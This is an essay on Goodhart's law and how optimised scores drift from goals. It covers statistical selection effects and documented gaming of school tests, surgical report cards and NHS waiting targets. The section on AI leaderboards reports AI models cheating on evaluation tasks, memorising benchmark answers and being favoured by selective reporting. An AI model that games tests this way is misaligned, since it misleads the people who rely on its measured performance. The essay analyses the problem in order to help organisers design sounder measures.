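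The people who make this argument also worry about a downward spiral. A person works hard, sees no sign that it has helped, concludes that he is useness and puts in less effort, and then really does achieve less. Whether his conclusion is reasonable depends on how often useful work leaves a visible sign. Suppose useful work leaves a sign one time in ten and useless work never does. If he first thought his work had a 50% chance of being useful, he should lower that only to 47% after seeing no sign. If useful work left a sign nine times in ten, he should lower it to 9%.

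Some people's impact doesn't show up in their scores, which is a good reason not to treat a low score as proof of failure, particularly in research on existential risk. This argument helps a funder much less, because a person with hidden impact and a person with none may look exactly alike. Its supporters accept that praising undocumented work could send money to ineffective charities. A funder can look for other evidence, for example by asking a person's colleagues what would have gone worse without him, but shouldn't assume that hidden impact exists.

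### Value capture

Someone in that spiral still wants to do good but thinks he is failing. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes people whose aims have changed. A person with rich and subtle values meets a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts basing his decisions on it instead. A forum user might begin by wanting to help people think clearly about pandemics, check his karma to see whether his posts are useful, and a year later be choosing subjects by how much karma they will bring.

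Value capture differs from gaming, which means raising the score by actions that do not advance the goal. People who game a score usually know they are doing it, but someone who has come to value the score itself may believe he is succeeding, so reminding him of the goal may not help.

Besides the loss of detail, Nguyen objects that people who take their values from a score let its designers decide what matters to them. The designers probably chose something that an institution could count easily and compare across thousands of people. His book *The Score* (2026) contrasts such measures with the scoring systems of games. A player can care intensely about points for an evening and then stop when the game ends, whereas a standing score has no natural stopping point.

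*Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals*, a 2016 essay, gives a mild example from its author's own use of Twitter. He had no definite aim and found himself drifting towards followers and retweets. Posts linking to his work got more "engagement" when he added a picture of an interesting quotation. When he looked at the figures more closely, he found that people were clicking on the picture to read it instead of opening the link, and that engagement had risen even though fewer people were reading the work.

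He blames the drift on not having decided what he wanted. A clearer goal would probably have helped him, since he could have counted visits to the link. But it only partly answers Nguyen, because some things people value lose something when written down as targets.

No one knows how often value capture happens. The studies of Stack Overflow, GitHub and Wikipedia recorded what people did, not what they cared about. Stack Overflow users went back to their old habits after earning a badge, which suggests that the badge influenced them temporarily without changing their values. A developer who abandoned his streak when the counter disappeared might have cared only about the number, or might have been glad of an excuse to rest.

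In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in these cases but is less sure what. Every proxy leaves out part of what people value, so an omission alone doesn't show that using one is a mistake. Proxies also help people make decisions when what they care about is too complicated to measure. Someone who wants to be healthier, for example, can count his steps. For Neth, the important question is when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes, which can happen even if a person's values haven't changed.

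## Why an optimised score parts from the goal

An organiser who picks the highest score can get a worse result than she expected, even if nobody has tampered with the scores. If she also rewards the score, people change what they do, and the score may no longer measure what it used to. Economists and social scientists noticed these problems long before anyone worked out the statistics behind them.

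### What Goodhart and Campbell claimed

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly. Each bank looked for the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily, and tried to steer that measure towards a target. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. Shocks such as the rise in oil prices explained part of this, but as the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

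At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this partly as a joke and based it on a few observations, with no theory behind it. He was surprised when people began to treat it as a law.

*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates the law with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, in a traditional society, births a year or so later. A government might therefore restrict ring sales to slow population growth. The policy would fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation was real, but it depended on the customs and rules in force when the data were collected.

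The social scientist Donald Campbell (1979) argued in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He pointed out that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, although the vote had far more safeguards. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had based political decisions on the census.

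Goodhart's law concerns a relationship that stops holding, which can happen without anyone cheating, as when couples marry without rings. Campbell had in mind people with something to gain from the number, and he expected the work to suffer as well as the measurement. In a school, test results would stop showing what pupils know under Goodhart's law, and under Campbell's the lessons would also get worse.

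Most people know the idea in anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version leaves out Campbell's second claim.

Goodhart later added that the authorities may contribute to the problem. Once they have announced a target, they want to report success, so they may ignore manipulation they see. A funder who has publicised a large prize could face the same temptation.

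### Four ways the link can break

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They describe four ways this can occur.

A *regressional* effect occurs when we select for high scores that contain noise. In an essay contest, the winning mark usually reflects both a good essay and a generous judge, so the essay tends to be worse than its mark suggests. This happens even if nobody reacts to the scoring, and it affects every imperfect score.

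An *extremal* effect occurs when people push a score beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. Suppose that walking *s* thousand steps a day brings a health benefit of *s*(50 − *s*). Between 5,000 and 10,000 steps, the benefit rises from 225 to 400 in nearly a straight line, so a step-count leaderboard ranks ordinary walkers well. But the benefit peaks at 25,000 steps and then falls, so someone who walks 45,000 to stay at the top of the leaderboard gets the same benefit as someone who walks 5,000.

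The organiser errs here by extending a simple formula too far. The measurement can also fail at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Past data can show how noisy a score is within the usual range but give little warning of a sharp change outside it.

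A *causal* effect occurs when the organiser changes the score without changing whatever made it a sign of the goal. Suppose the best essays in past contests were long because their authors had a lot to say. If the organiser now requires at least 8,000 words, she will get longer essays from people who have no more to say than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar risk for AI models that grade answers. If informative answers tend to be long, the grader may learn to favour length, and choosing answers by its grades will then produce longer answers that are no better.

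Someone trying to raise a score can also disrupt a step that links it to the goal. Readers recommend good papers, and recommendations bring downloads, so downloads are a fair guide to quality. If a funder emails every paper to a large mailing list, downloads will rise but will no longer indicate which papers are good.

The quality of the papers doesn't change in that example, but sometimes the goal improves while the score becomes less informative. Suppose practice makes people better forecasters and also raises their marks on an entrance quiz. A funder who trains everyone may improve their forecasts but make the quiz nearly useless for telling the forecasters apart.

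An *adversarial* effect comes from other people pursuing their own aims. The organiser's reward may create the motive, as in colonial Hanoi, where the government paid for rat tails and, according to the University of Bonn (2023), some people set up rat farms. But people can also exploit a ranking that offers them no reward. Suppose a funder ranks grant applications partly on how polished they are, and a software company offers free editing to anyone whose project uses its product. Projects that use the product will be overrepresented among the winners, which promotes the company's software.

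### Picking the highest score

The size of a regressional effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose 100 people enter a contest, and each entry gets:

*score = true value + error*

True value and error are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The organiser sees only the scores and picks the highest.

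The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is, on average, 2.51. Scores vary more than true values do, because they include the error as well. Their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. To find the true value behind a score, the organiser can use the rule:

*expected true value = score × variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)*

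Both variances are 1, so she should expect half of any score to be error. The winner's expected true value is therefore about 1.77. The best entry has an average true value of 2.51, but she often misses it because another entry was luckier. The table shows what happens as the number of entrants grows.

| Entrants | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
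| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

An entry picked at random would have an expected true value of 0, so even this noisy score is well worth using. Selecting from a larger field keeps improving the winner, but it also increases the organiser's disappointment if she takes the winning score at face value.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a general form of this result. When someone picks the best of many candidates by a proxy, the genuine share of the gain equals the square of the correlation between proxy and goal. The correlation here is 0.71, so about half of the gain is genuine. By this formula, the genuine improvement keeps growing as optimisation gets stronger, so the paper goes too far in concluding that only better proxies help.

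Scores are much less reliable for ranking the leaders against each other than for ranking the whole field, as on Kaggle's public leaderboards. In a very large field, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all entrants but only about 0.30 among the top 1%. Manheim gives the example of basketball, where tall people are better on average, but the best few players among very tall people are unlikely to be the very tallest.

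*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional effect the easiest to overcome, because the organiser can correct for noise with a rule like the one above. If every score is equally noisy, the correction lowers her expectations but leaves the winner unchanged. When some scores are more reliable than others, it can change who wins. Suppose one judge gives an entry 3.0, and four independent judges give another an average of 2.4. Averaging four marks cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, so the expected true values are 1.5 and 1.92, and the entry with the lower score is probably better.

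The correction requires knowing how many attempts each team made before reporting its score. Suppose one team submits its first attempt, while another makes 100 equally good attempts and reports the highest score. The second team's score will be about 2.5 points higher on average, purely by luck. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) warns that researchers have more reason to search for a lucky result as competition grows, and that AI makes each further attempt easier.

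### Rare but very large errors

The normal distribution makes huge errors almost impossible. In the example, an error above 5 occurs about three times in ten million. Many real quantities, such as financial returns, have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution.

Suppose each entry in the contest also has one chance in 1,000 of receiving an extra 100 to 1,000 points, perhaps because somebody typed a figure in the wrong column. With ten entrants, this hardly ever happens, and the winner's expected true value is 1.08, almost the same as before. With 100 entrants it is 1.60. With 1,000, at least one entry will probably have received the extra points, and the expected true value falls to 0.84. With 10,000 it is almost exactly 0, because the winner is the entry with the largest mistake. An organiser with 10,000 entries would do better to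 look at only 100 of them.

She would surely notice a mark of 700 on an essay, but an equally large error in impact estimates like the forum script's could easily go unnoticed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. They consider an organiser who accepts anything that scores above a threshold and keeps raising it. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of what she accepts falls back to the average for all candidates. If the error has a light enough tail instead, and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising as she raises the threshold.

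If scoring errors are normally distributed, an entry usually has to be both good and lucky to get a very high score, but if the errors are heavy-tailed, one very large lucky error is usually enough, and it can fall on any entry.

Selection can even favour the worse entries among those that pass, because their scores can be higher on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. With such errors, the higher a cut-off is, the more the errors above it tend to exceed it. Suppose that errors above any large value are on average 50% larger than that value, and that an entry needs a score of 10 to pass. An entry with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, so if it passes, its error and score both average 15. An entry with a true value of 1 needs an error of only 9,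 so if it passes, its error averages 13.5 and its score 14.5.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from this case. If the correlation between score and goal is *ρ*, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) may be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.9, this threshold is about half the candidates. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule doesn't apply to every contest, though. In the example with normal errors, the correlation was only 0.71, yet picking one entry out of 10,000 still gave a better winner than picking one out of 100.

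Heavy tails can also work in the organiser's favour. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that if true values have a heavier tail than errors, the highest scores become an excellent guide to true value. A few inventions are worth thousands of times more than most others. An organiser who sees an extremely high score therefore has to judge whether exceptional entries or equally large scoring errors are more common.

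### When errors depend on quality

These results mostly assume that errors fall on good and bad entries alike. That is doubtful when entrants can influence their own scores, since a team with a poor entry has more reason to cheat. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption. When true value and error are both normally distributed and true values vary more than errors do, a link between the two doesn't change the basic result. The correlation between score and goal fades among the top entries, but their true value continues to rise, a pattern Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign.

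They then built a case in which the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest when the true value is lowest. Selecting more strictly then pushes the expected true value towards its minimum, so the organiser does worse than if she chose at random. The case is artificial, but it describes the danger of cheating quite well.

Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues give an example that fits a panel of judges who recognise very good and very bad work but mark everything in between erratically. Suppose true values again follow the standard normal distribution, and the panel makes no error on values above 1 or below −1. For ordinary entries, with values in between, its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The chance that an entry has a true value above 6 is about one in a billion, while the chance that it is ordinary but scores above 6 is more than one in a thousand.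 Nearly everything that scores above 6 is therefore ordinary, even though the panel's errors average zero at every level of quality.

There is little evidence on how heavy-tailed the errors in real scores are. Kwa and colleagues examined two models of a kind often used in AI training to grade an AI system's answers. The grades mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Yet they note that in earlier experiments, pushing such grades too high made the answers worse. They suspect that the grading errors depend on the quality of the answers, which would reconcile the two findings.

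El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a simulation of a website that recommends content to a user. They chose between 100,000 candidate algorithms using a score that underestimated how far the user's tastes would shift towards whatever the site had already shown him. Score and goal had a correlation of 0.8 across the candidates, but the algorithm with the top score achieved only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real websites, but it shows that the top-scoring algorithm can do badly on the goal even when score and goal are well correlated overall.

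### Two tasks and one bonus

So far the organiser has been choosing among existing entries. When she pays for a score, she also affects how people divide their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about teachers and test scores rests on a model with several tasks, or just two in its simplest version.

Suppose someone is happy to work ten hours a week and doesn't mind how he divides them. He spends *m* hours on a task that his employer can measure and *u* hours on one that she can't. A teacher might divide his time between drilling arithmetic and encouraging curiosity. The job needs both, and its output is:

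*output = √(m × u)*

On a flat wage, the worker has no reason to neglect either task and willingly spends five hours on each, as the employer asks. Output is √(5 × 5) = 5. The employer then offers a bonus of one dollar for each hour on the measured task. Each hour he moves from the unmeasured task earns him a dollar for no extra work, so he moves all five. Output is now √(10 × 0) = 0, although his measured performance has doubled.

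Even a bonus of a cent an hour would have the same effect. He hasn't cheated, either. Every hour he reports is an hour of useful work, but he does none of the other work that goes with it.

This collapse depends on strong assumptions. Most people care at least a little about how they do their job, and someone who dislikes neglecting the unmeasured task will stop moving hours away from it when the bonus no longer makes up for the neglect. If he moves only one hour, output falls from 5 to 4.90, and if he moves three, it falls to 4. A small bonus may do little harm when the worker is conscientious, but a large one could still do a lot of harm.

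The model also fixes the total at ten hours, but employers usually offer a bonus to get more work. If the bonus persuades the worker to put in 14 hours, nine on the measured task and five on the other, output rises to 6.7. If either task could substitute for the other, shifting time between them would matter much less. The bonus is most dangerous when the job needs both tasks, the worker has little preference between them, and he can't or won't work longer.

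Contests can create the same problem. If the rules count only a model's accuracy, even careful AI researchers may put off checking how it fails until after the deadline.

### Objections to the law

Some writers think people blame Goodhart's law for failures that have simpler causes, such as a test that encourages bad teaching because it tests the wrong thing. *goodhart's law, slight return*, an essay on management, argues that Strathern's version can't be right. Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which helped introduce inflation targets, so he can hardly have opposed targets in general. The number of smallpox cases also remains a good measure of smallpox when a vaccination programme aims to reduce it. On this view, the law applies only to indirect measures, which an organiser uses because they have moved with the goal in the past.

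Readers of the essay replied that almost every measure is indirect. A health ministry counts only the smallpox cases that somebody has detected and reported, so it can lower the count by testing fewer people. Some readers also doubted that any test could cover everything people want from education.

The objection is still useful because it suggests asking whether a failed score would have misled people even if nobody had reacted to it. An English test that contains no writing never showed whether pupils could write, so the fault lies in the measurement. Manheim mentions a similar fault in counting all dietary fat together, though different fats affect health differently. By contrast, the test that sampled 20 of 100 topics gave an accurate picture until the teacher began to drill those 20. A better measure will fix the first kind of fault, but choosing more topics would only have delayed the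 second.

A different objection is that Goodhart's law exaggerates the problems with scores. Goodhart said only that regularities "tend" to collapse. Steele notes that a related argument by the economist Robert Lucas is less pessimistic, because Lucas thought economists could still make useful forecasts if their models included how people would react to a new policy. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023) applies this approach to scoring formulas such as those lenders use, and finds that designers who ignore the cost of manipulation choose formulas that are worse for society.

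*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also warns against assuming that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always makes things worse. The examples above support this. With normal errors, choosing the best of ten by a very noisy score gained more than one standard deviation. Even with rare, enormous errors, choosing the best of 100 did far better than choosing at random, and problems arose when the field was much larger.

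*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents that pursue a crude version of what people want. It proves that such an agent would cause a catastrophe if it were capable enough, but that a suitable proxy can still improve on present conditions if the agent's abilities are limited enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". The result shows what is possible in a mathematical model, but an organiser can't use it to find the safe limit or to check whether her own proxy is suitable.

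### When a score stays useful

How long a score remains useful depends on the strength of the incentive as well as on the score. A modest bonus, or a ranking that people check once a year, may never push them far enough for its faults to matter. A large prize puts much more pressure on the same number, and the organiser then has more to check:

- The cheapest way to raise the score should be to advance the goal. A Kaggle contestant can raise his score on hidden cases mainly by predicting better, whereas padding an essay is easier than having another idea.
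- The score should cover every part of the work that the goal can't do without, unless people have their own reasons to keep doing the rest.
- Extreme errors should be rarer than extremely good entries, and poor entries shouldn't be the ones with the largest errors.
- The entries at the top should resemble those on which somebody has compared the score with the goal.
- The organiser's own rules should leave intact whatever made the score a sign of the goal in the first place.

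*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends testing a proxy under the same pressure it will face in use. A sponsor of a vaccine prize can do this by running a trial of the winning vaccine. A sponsor of essays on existential risk can ask new judges to mark the winning essay. If the first panel gave it 3.55 and the new judges give it 1.77, about half of the winning mark was luck. But if the new judges share the first panel's mistaken ideas about what reduces the risk, their marks will agree and the error will go unnoticed.

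## Recorded cases of distorted scores

People who game a score usually try to hide it, and a rising score looks much the same whether the work has improved or not. To tell whether it has, a researcher needs evidence that the people being scored could not control, such as a retest, a survey, or figures from a place with no such score. Most of the good evidence comes from schools and hospitals, because governments have attached serious consequences to their scores and kept detailed records.

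### Test scores in Chicago

Every May, pupils in Chicago's public schools took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam in reading and mathematics. Until 1996, parents and teachers mainly used the results to see how a child was doing. Then the district's new chief executive attached consequences to the scores. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and the district could eventually close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. Pupils in three grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up.

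Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who had cheated on their pupils' behalf. They had every answer that pupils in grades three to seven gave between 1993 and 2000. They couldn't tell whether staff had changed the answer sheets afterwards, given out answers during the exam or taught the questions beforehand. Changing the sheets would have been easy, since school staff routinely rubbed out stray marks before sending them off.

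Cheating tends to produce a gain that doesn't last. A class that has really learned more should keep much of its gain, whereas a class whose teacher supplied the answers will probably fall back the next year. Jacob and Levitt ranked classes by how much their scores had risen, from 0 for the smallest gain to 1 for the largest, and calculated:

*fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²*

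A class that ranks in the middle both years gets 0.5. A class that ranks at 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next gets 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71.

The answers can also reveal cheating. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of questions for much of the class, so the researchers searched for blocks of identical answers very unlikely to occur by chance. They also looked for classes that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

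A class can have suspicious answers or a large swing in its scores without cheating, but it rarely has both. Suppose 5% of ordinary classes have large swings. Among 1,000 classes with suspicious answers, about 50 should have large swings by chance. If 250 do, cheating probably explains the other 200. With this kind of comparison, Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in 4 to 5% of classrooms each year on at least one of four tests.

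The true figure is probably higher. When the researchers changed six answers on the answer sheets of half of a class, their method detected fewer than 60% of the cases. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated classes in which a good teacher had produced a gain of the same size.

In 2002 the school district let them check their suspicions. It retested more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the exam, under conditions that prevented staff from cheating. The table shows how much the average score had risen since the previous spring on the ordinary exam and on the retest.

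| Classrooms | Reading, exam | Reading, retest | Maths, exam | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

More than half of the most suspicious classes' gain in reading disappeared within weeks. The classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept nearly all of theirs, which is strong evidence that the method could tell good teaching from cheating. (A few classes picked at random, with both subjects combined, went from 14.5 to 12.2.)

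The middle row may worry a parent most. On the exam, these classes looked much like the rest of the city, where the average gain was 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in maths. The retest suggests that the pupils had learned only about half as much as they should have, and that somebody had covered it up.

Staff also seem to have chosen which pupils to help. They cheated most often for those who had scored between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally the year before, just below the line used to decide whether a school went on probation.

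### Report cards for heart surgeons

Surgeons can improve their figures by choosing their patients, without falsifying anything. In December 1990 New York State began to publish each hospital's deaths after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. A few unlucky deaths could put a surgeon at the bottom of the list. Patients could see the figures, and insurers and large employers used such figures to choose hospitals and doctors for their networks, although no bonus depended on them.

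Both states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients had been, but only as far as the records showed. Suppose the formula used for this predicts, from the records, that two patients each have a 4% risk of dying. The surgeon who examines them can see that one is frail, with a risk of 6%, and the other sturdy, with a risk of 2%. If he operates only on sturdy patients, half as many will die as the formula predicts, and he will look like an excellent surgeon.

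Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested for this in *Is More Information Better?*, using records from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. They judged how ill patients were by how much hospital care the patients had needed in the year before treatment. After the report cards appeared, the patients given bypasses in the two states were 3.7% to 5.3% healthier on this measure, relative to the trend in other states.

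People admitted with heart attacks showed no similar improvement in health, which suggests that elderly people in New York and Pennsylvania were not simply getting healthier. Surgeons can't choose who is in this group because heart attacks are emergencies. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

Dranove and colleagues then followed the heart-attack patients for a year, whether or not they had surgery. The share who received a bypass rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%, and the whole increase was among healthier patients. Among patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, the share who returned with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Deaths in this group also rose, but the increase was clear under only one of two assumptions about when the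 report cards began to matter in New York. Hospitals spent more on both groups.

Earlier studies looked only at patients who had the operation, and found that New York's report cards led to dramatic improvements in the quality of care. But if surgeons turn away the riskiest patients, the death rate among those they accept will fall even if the surgery is no better, because the patients they turned away aren't counted.

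The report cards also did some good, because severely ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that patients were worse off overall, at least in the short run. This conclusion assumes that nothing else changed heart care in the two states at the same time. The researchers still found harm to sicker patients when they compared New York and Pennsylvania only with New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland, which makes a purely regional explanation less likely. The study ends in 1994, so it can't show whether hospitals later improved enough to make up for the harm.

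### Waiting times in England

In English hospitals, people gamed a scoring system while the service also got better. From 2000 the government set targets for the National Health Service, mostly for waiting times. It rated each hospital or ambulance service from zero to three stars and published the results. Managers could lose their jobs if they did badly and got more freedom to run their hospitals if they did well. In *What's measured is what matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) called the system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning.

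| Target | Reported improvement | Evidence of distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances should reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | Some services managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but by early 2003 the worst managed nearly 70% | A third of services had "corrected" their response times |
| Emergency departments should deal with patients within 4 hours | The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while performance was under measurement |
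| Nobody should wait more than a set number of months for planned treatment | Almost nobody waited over 12 months by March 2003, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland | Nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 records |

Inspectors could spot altered ambulance times from their pattern. The number of responses should fall gradually each minute after its peak. In the suspicious services, it spiked at eight minutes and then dropped sharply, as though staff had rewritten times of eight or nine minutes to fall within the target. Services also differed in what they called life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%.

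Some responses to targets hurt people. At one large hospital, managers met the target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Staff reports suggested that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, probably an undercount. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff could be sure of seeing them within four hours, which made the ambulances unavailable to anyone else.

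When a hospital reports that it has met a target, its service may have improved all round, only where it was measured, or in a way that defeats the target's purpose. Staff may also have changed the figures. The reported figure alone doesn't show which of these happened. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real, because the government had never systematically audited the data.

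Later research suggests that the targets did shorten waits for planned treatment. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but attached no such penalties to its targets. They estimated that the regime cut the share of people on the list who had waited more than six months by about 20%, and the share who had waited twelve months or more by about 60%. The size of the difference varied across their three data sources, but waits fell in all of them.

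That study couldn't test for side effects, but the same team tested for them in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008). They measured the waits of patients who received treatment, so hospitals could not produce the result by striking names off a list. The average wait fell by 13 days, and hospitals treated more planned cases. The researchers found no sign that emergency care suffered or that hospitals treated people in the wrong order to meet the deadlines.

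They did find some manipulation. A hospital could suspend a patient who wasn't medically ready or couldn't come on the date it offered, and time spent suspended didn't count towards the target. Once the targets were in force, hospitals suspended more patients and removed more from the list altogether. This gaming did not appear to harm anyone on the health measures the team examined, and it accounted for only part of the improvement.

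A patient survey provides a rough check on the waiting times reported by emergency departments. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of their patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been seen in that time. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the survey figure 77%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but unless the accuracy of their memories had changed, the departments had become faster, though they were never as fast as officially reported.

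The four-hour target may have saved lives. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated that it shortened affected patients' stays in the emergency department by 21 minutes and reduced mortality by 14%. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more to hospital. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports a smaller proportional effect on deaths within a year of the visit, which fell from 9% to 8.7% of patients. Because there were so many patients, that amounts to around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

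Gruber and colleagues based their estimates partly on how departures bunched around the four-hour mark. Bevan and Hood had treated a peak at four hours as a sign of gaming. The peak shows that hospitals were reacting to the deadline, but not whether patients were worse off as a result. It would look the same whether doctors hurried their decisions to meet the deadline or clerks changed the times on forms.

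On this evidence, the waiting-time targets probably did more good than harm, at least for the kinds of care that researchers have measured. Those did not include the eye patients' follow-up appointments.

### Citation counts

Universities often judge researchers by the *h*-index, the largest number *h* such that a person has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. A researcher with ten papers, each cited nine times, has an index of 9. If he writes an eleventh paper that cites the other ten, his index rises to 10, even though the earlier papers are no better and nobody else has read the new one.

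Manheim notes that the physicist who proposed the index recommended it partly because it was easy to calculate from an existing database. The index gives little credit for datasets and software, which other researchers may use heavily but cite less. Promotion rules that favour papers in leading journals have a similar effect. A researcher who wants a permanent post may do better to keep his data private and write more papers from it than to publish it. Manheim's argument from these incentives is plausible, but he doesn't measure how many researchers behave this way, so it is weaker evidence than the hospital and school studies.

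### AI leaderboards

AI companies compete for places on public rankings and advertise the results. Most rankings rest on a benchmark, a set of tasks anyone can use to compare models. A benchmark score can mislead because of something the company did, something the model did, or a fault in the test.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It found that some companies had privately tested several versions of a model and published only the best version's score. Because votes are noisy, the highest of many private scores is partly luck, which gives these companies an advantage over a rival that submits a single version. This can distort the ranking even if each published score is an accurate count of real votes.

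SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems, with automatic tests that decide whether a model has solved them. An audit published by OpenAI in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The models may therefore have remembered answers instead of working them out, which would make their scores too high. OpenAI also checked 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low. Since those 138 problems were 27.6% of the set, at least 16% of the set was faulty. Scores can be distorted in these ways without anyone cheating, though a model that passes a faulty test may have remembered the expected answer.

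Sometimes the model itself finds a way to pass without doing the task. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is judged by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at anywhere from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated.

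The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one. Counting those attempts as successes gives the model credit for fooling the test, while counting them as failures assumes that it could not have done the work properly. The higher figure would be doubtful anyway, since METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

A model's score also depends on the set-up used to test it. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% with one that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works. Using these features need not be gaming, because customers may benefit from them too. But a company can truthfully quote 99.9% beside a rival's score from the standard set-up, and most readers won't know that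 the comparison is unfair. ARC Prize uses the lower figure to compare models.

### High stakes and weak checks

In most of these cases, a lot depended on one prominent number, and the people being scored had some control over what went into it. These conditions differed between classrooms in Chicago, so the Chicago records can be used to test whether they matter.

After the district raised the stakes, cheating increased in classes where pupils had been doing badly. In classes one standard deviation below the average, the two new policies raised the rate of cheating on any one test by about 0.4 and 0.65 percentage points, from a base of 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above the average, which had little to fear, showed no significant change. The threat of replacing a school's staff was apparently enough to increase cheating, since the district did not carry it out at any elementary school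 during those years.

Teachers were also about 50% more likely to cheat when they supervised their own pupils' exam. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, presumably because the grades took different tests and a teacher would have needed two sets of answers. It was more common in classes where more of the pupils' scores counted in the official results.

In England, the people in charge may have been reluctant to check the figures. Improper waiting lists at five of the nine trusts that had them came to light only after outsiders applied pressure. Bevan and Hood suggest that ministers who wanted to announce shorter waits had little reason to question the figures. Goodhart described the same temptation for authorities with a target to meet.

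Better auditing would have caught the altered ambulance times, but it would not have helped much with the heart surgeons, because an auditor could have confirmed every death on New York's report cards without learning anything about the patients whom surgeons had refused to treat.

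## Prizes for work on existential risk

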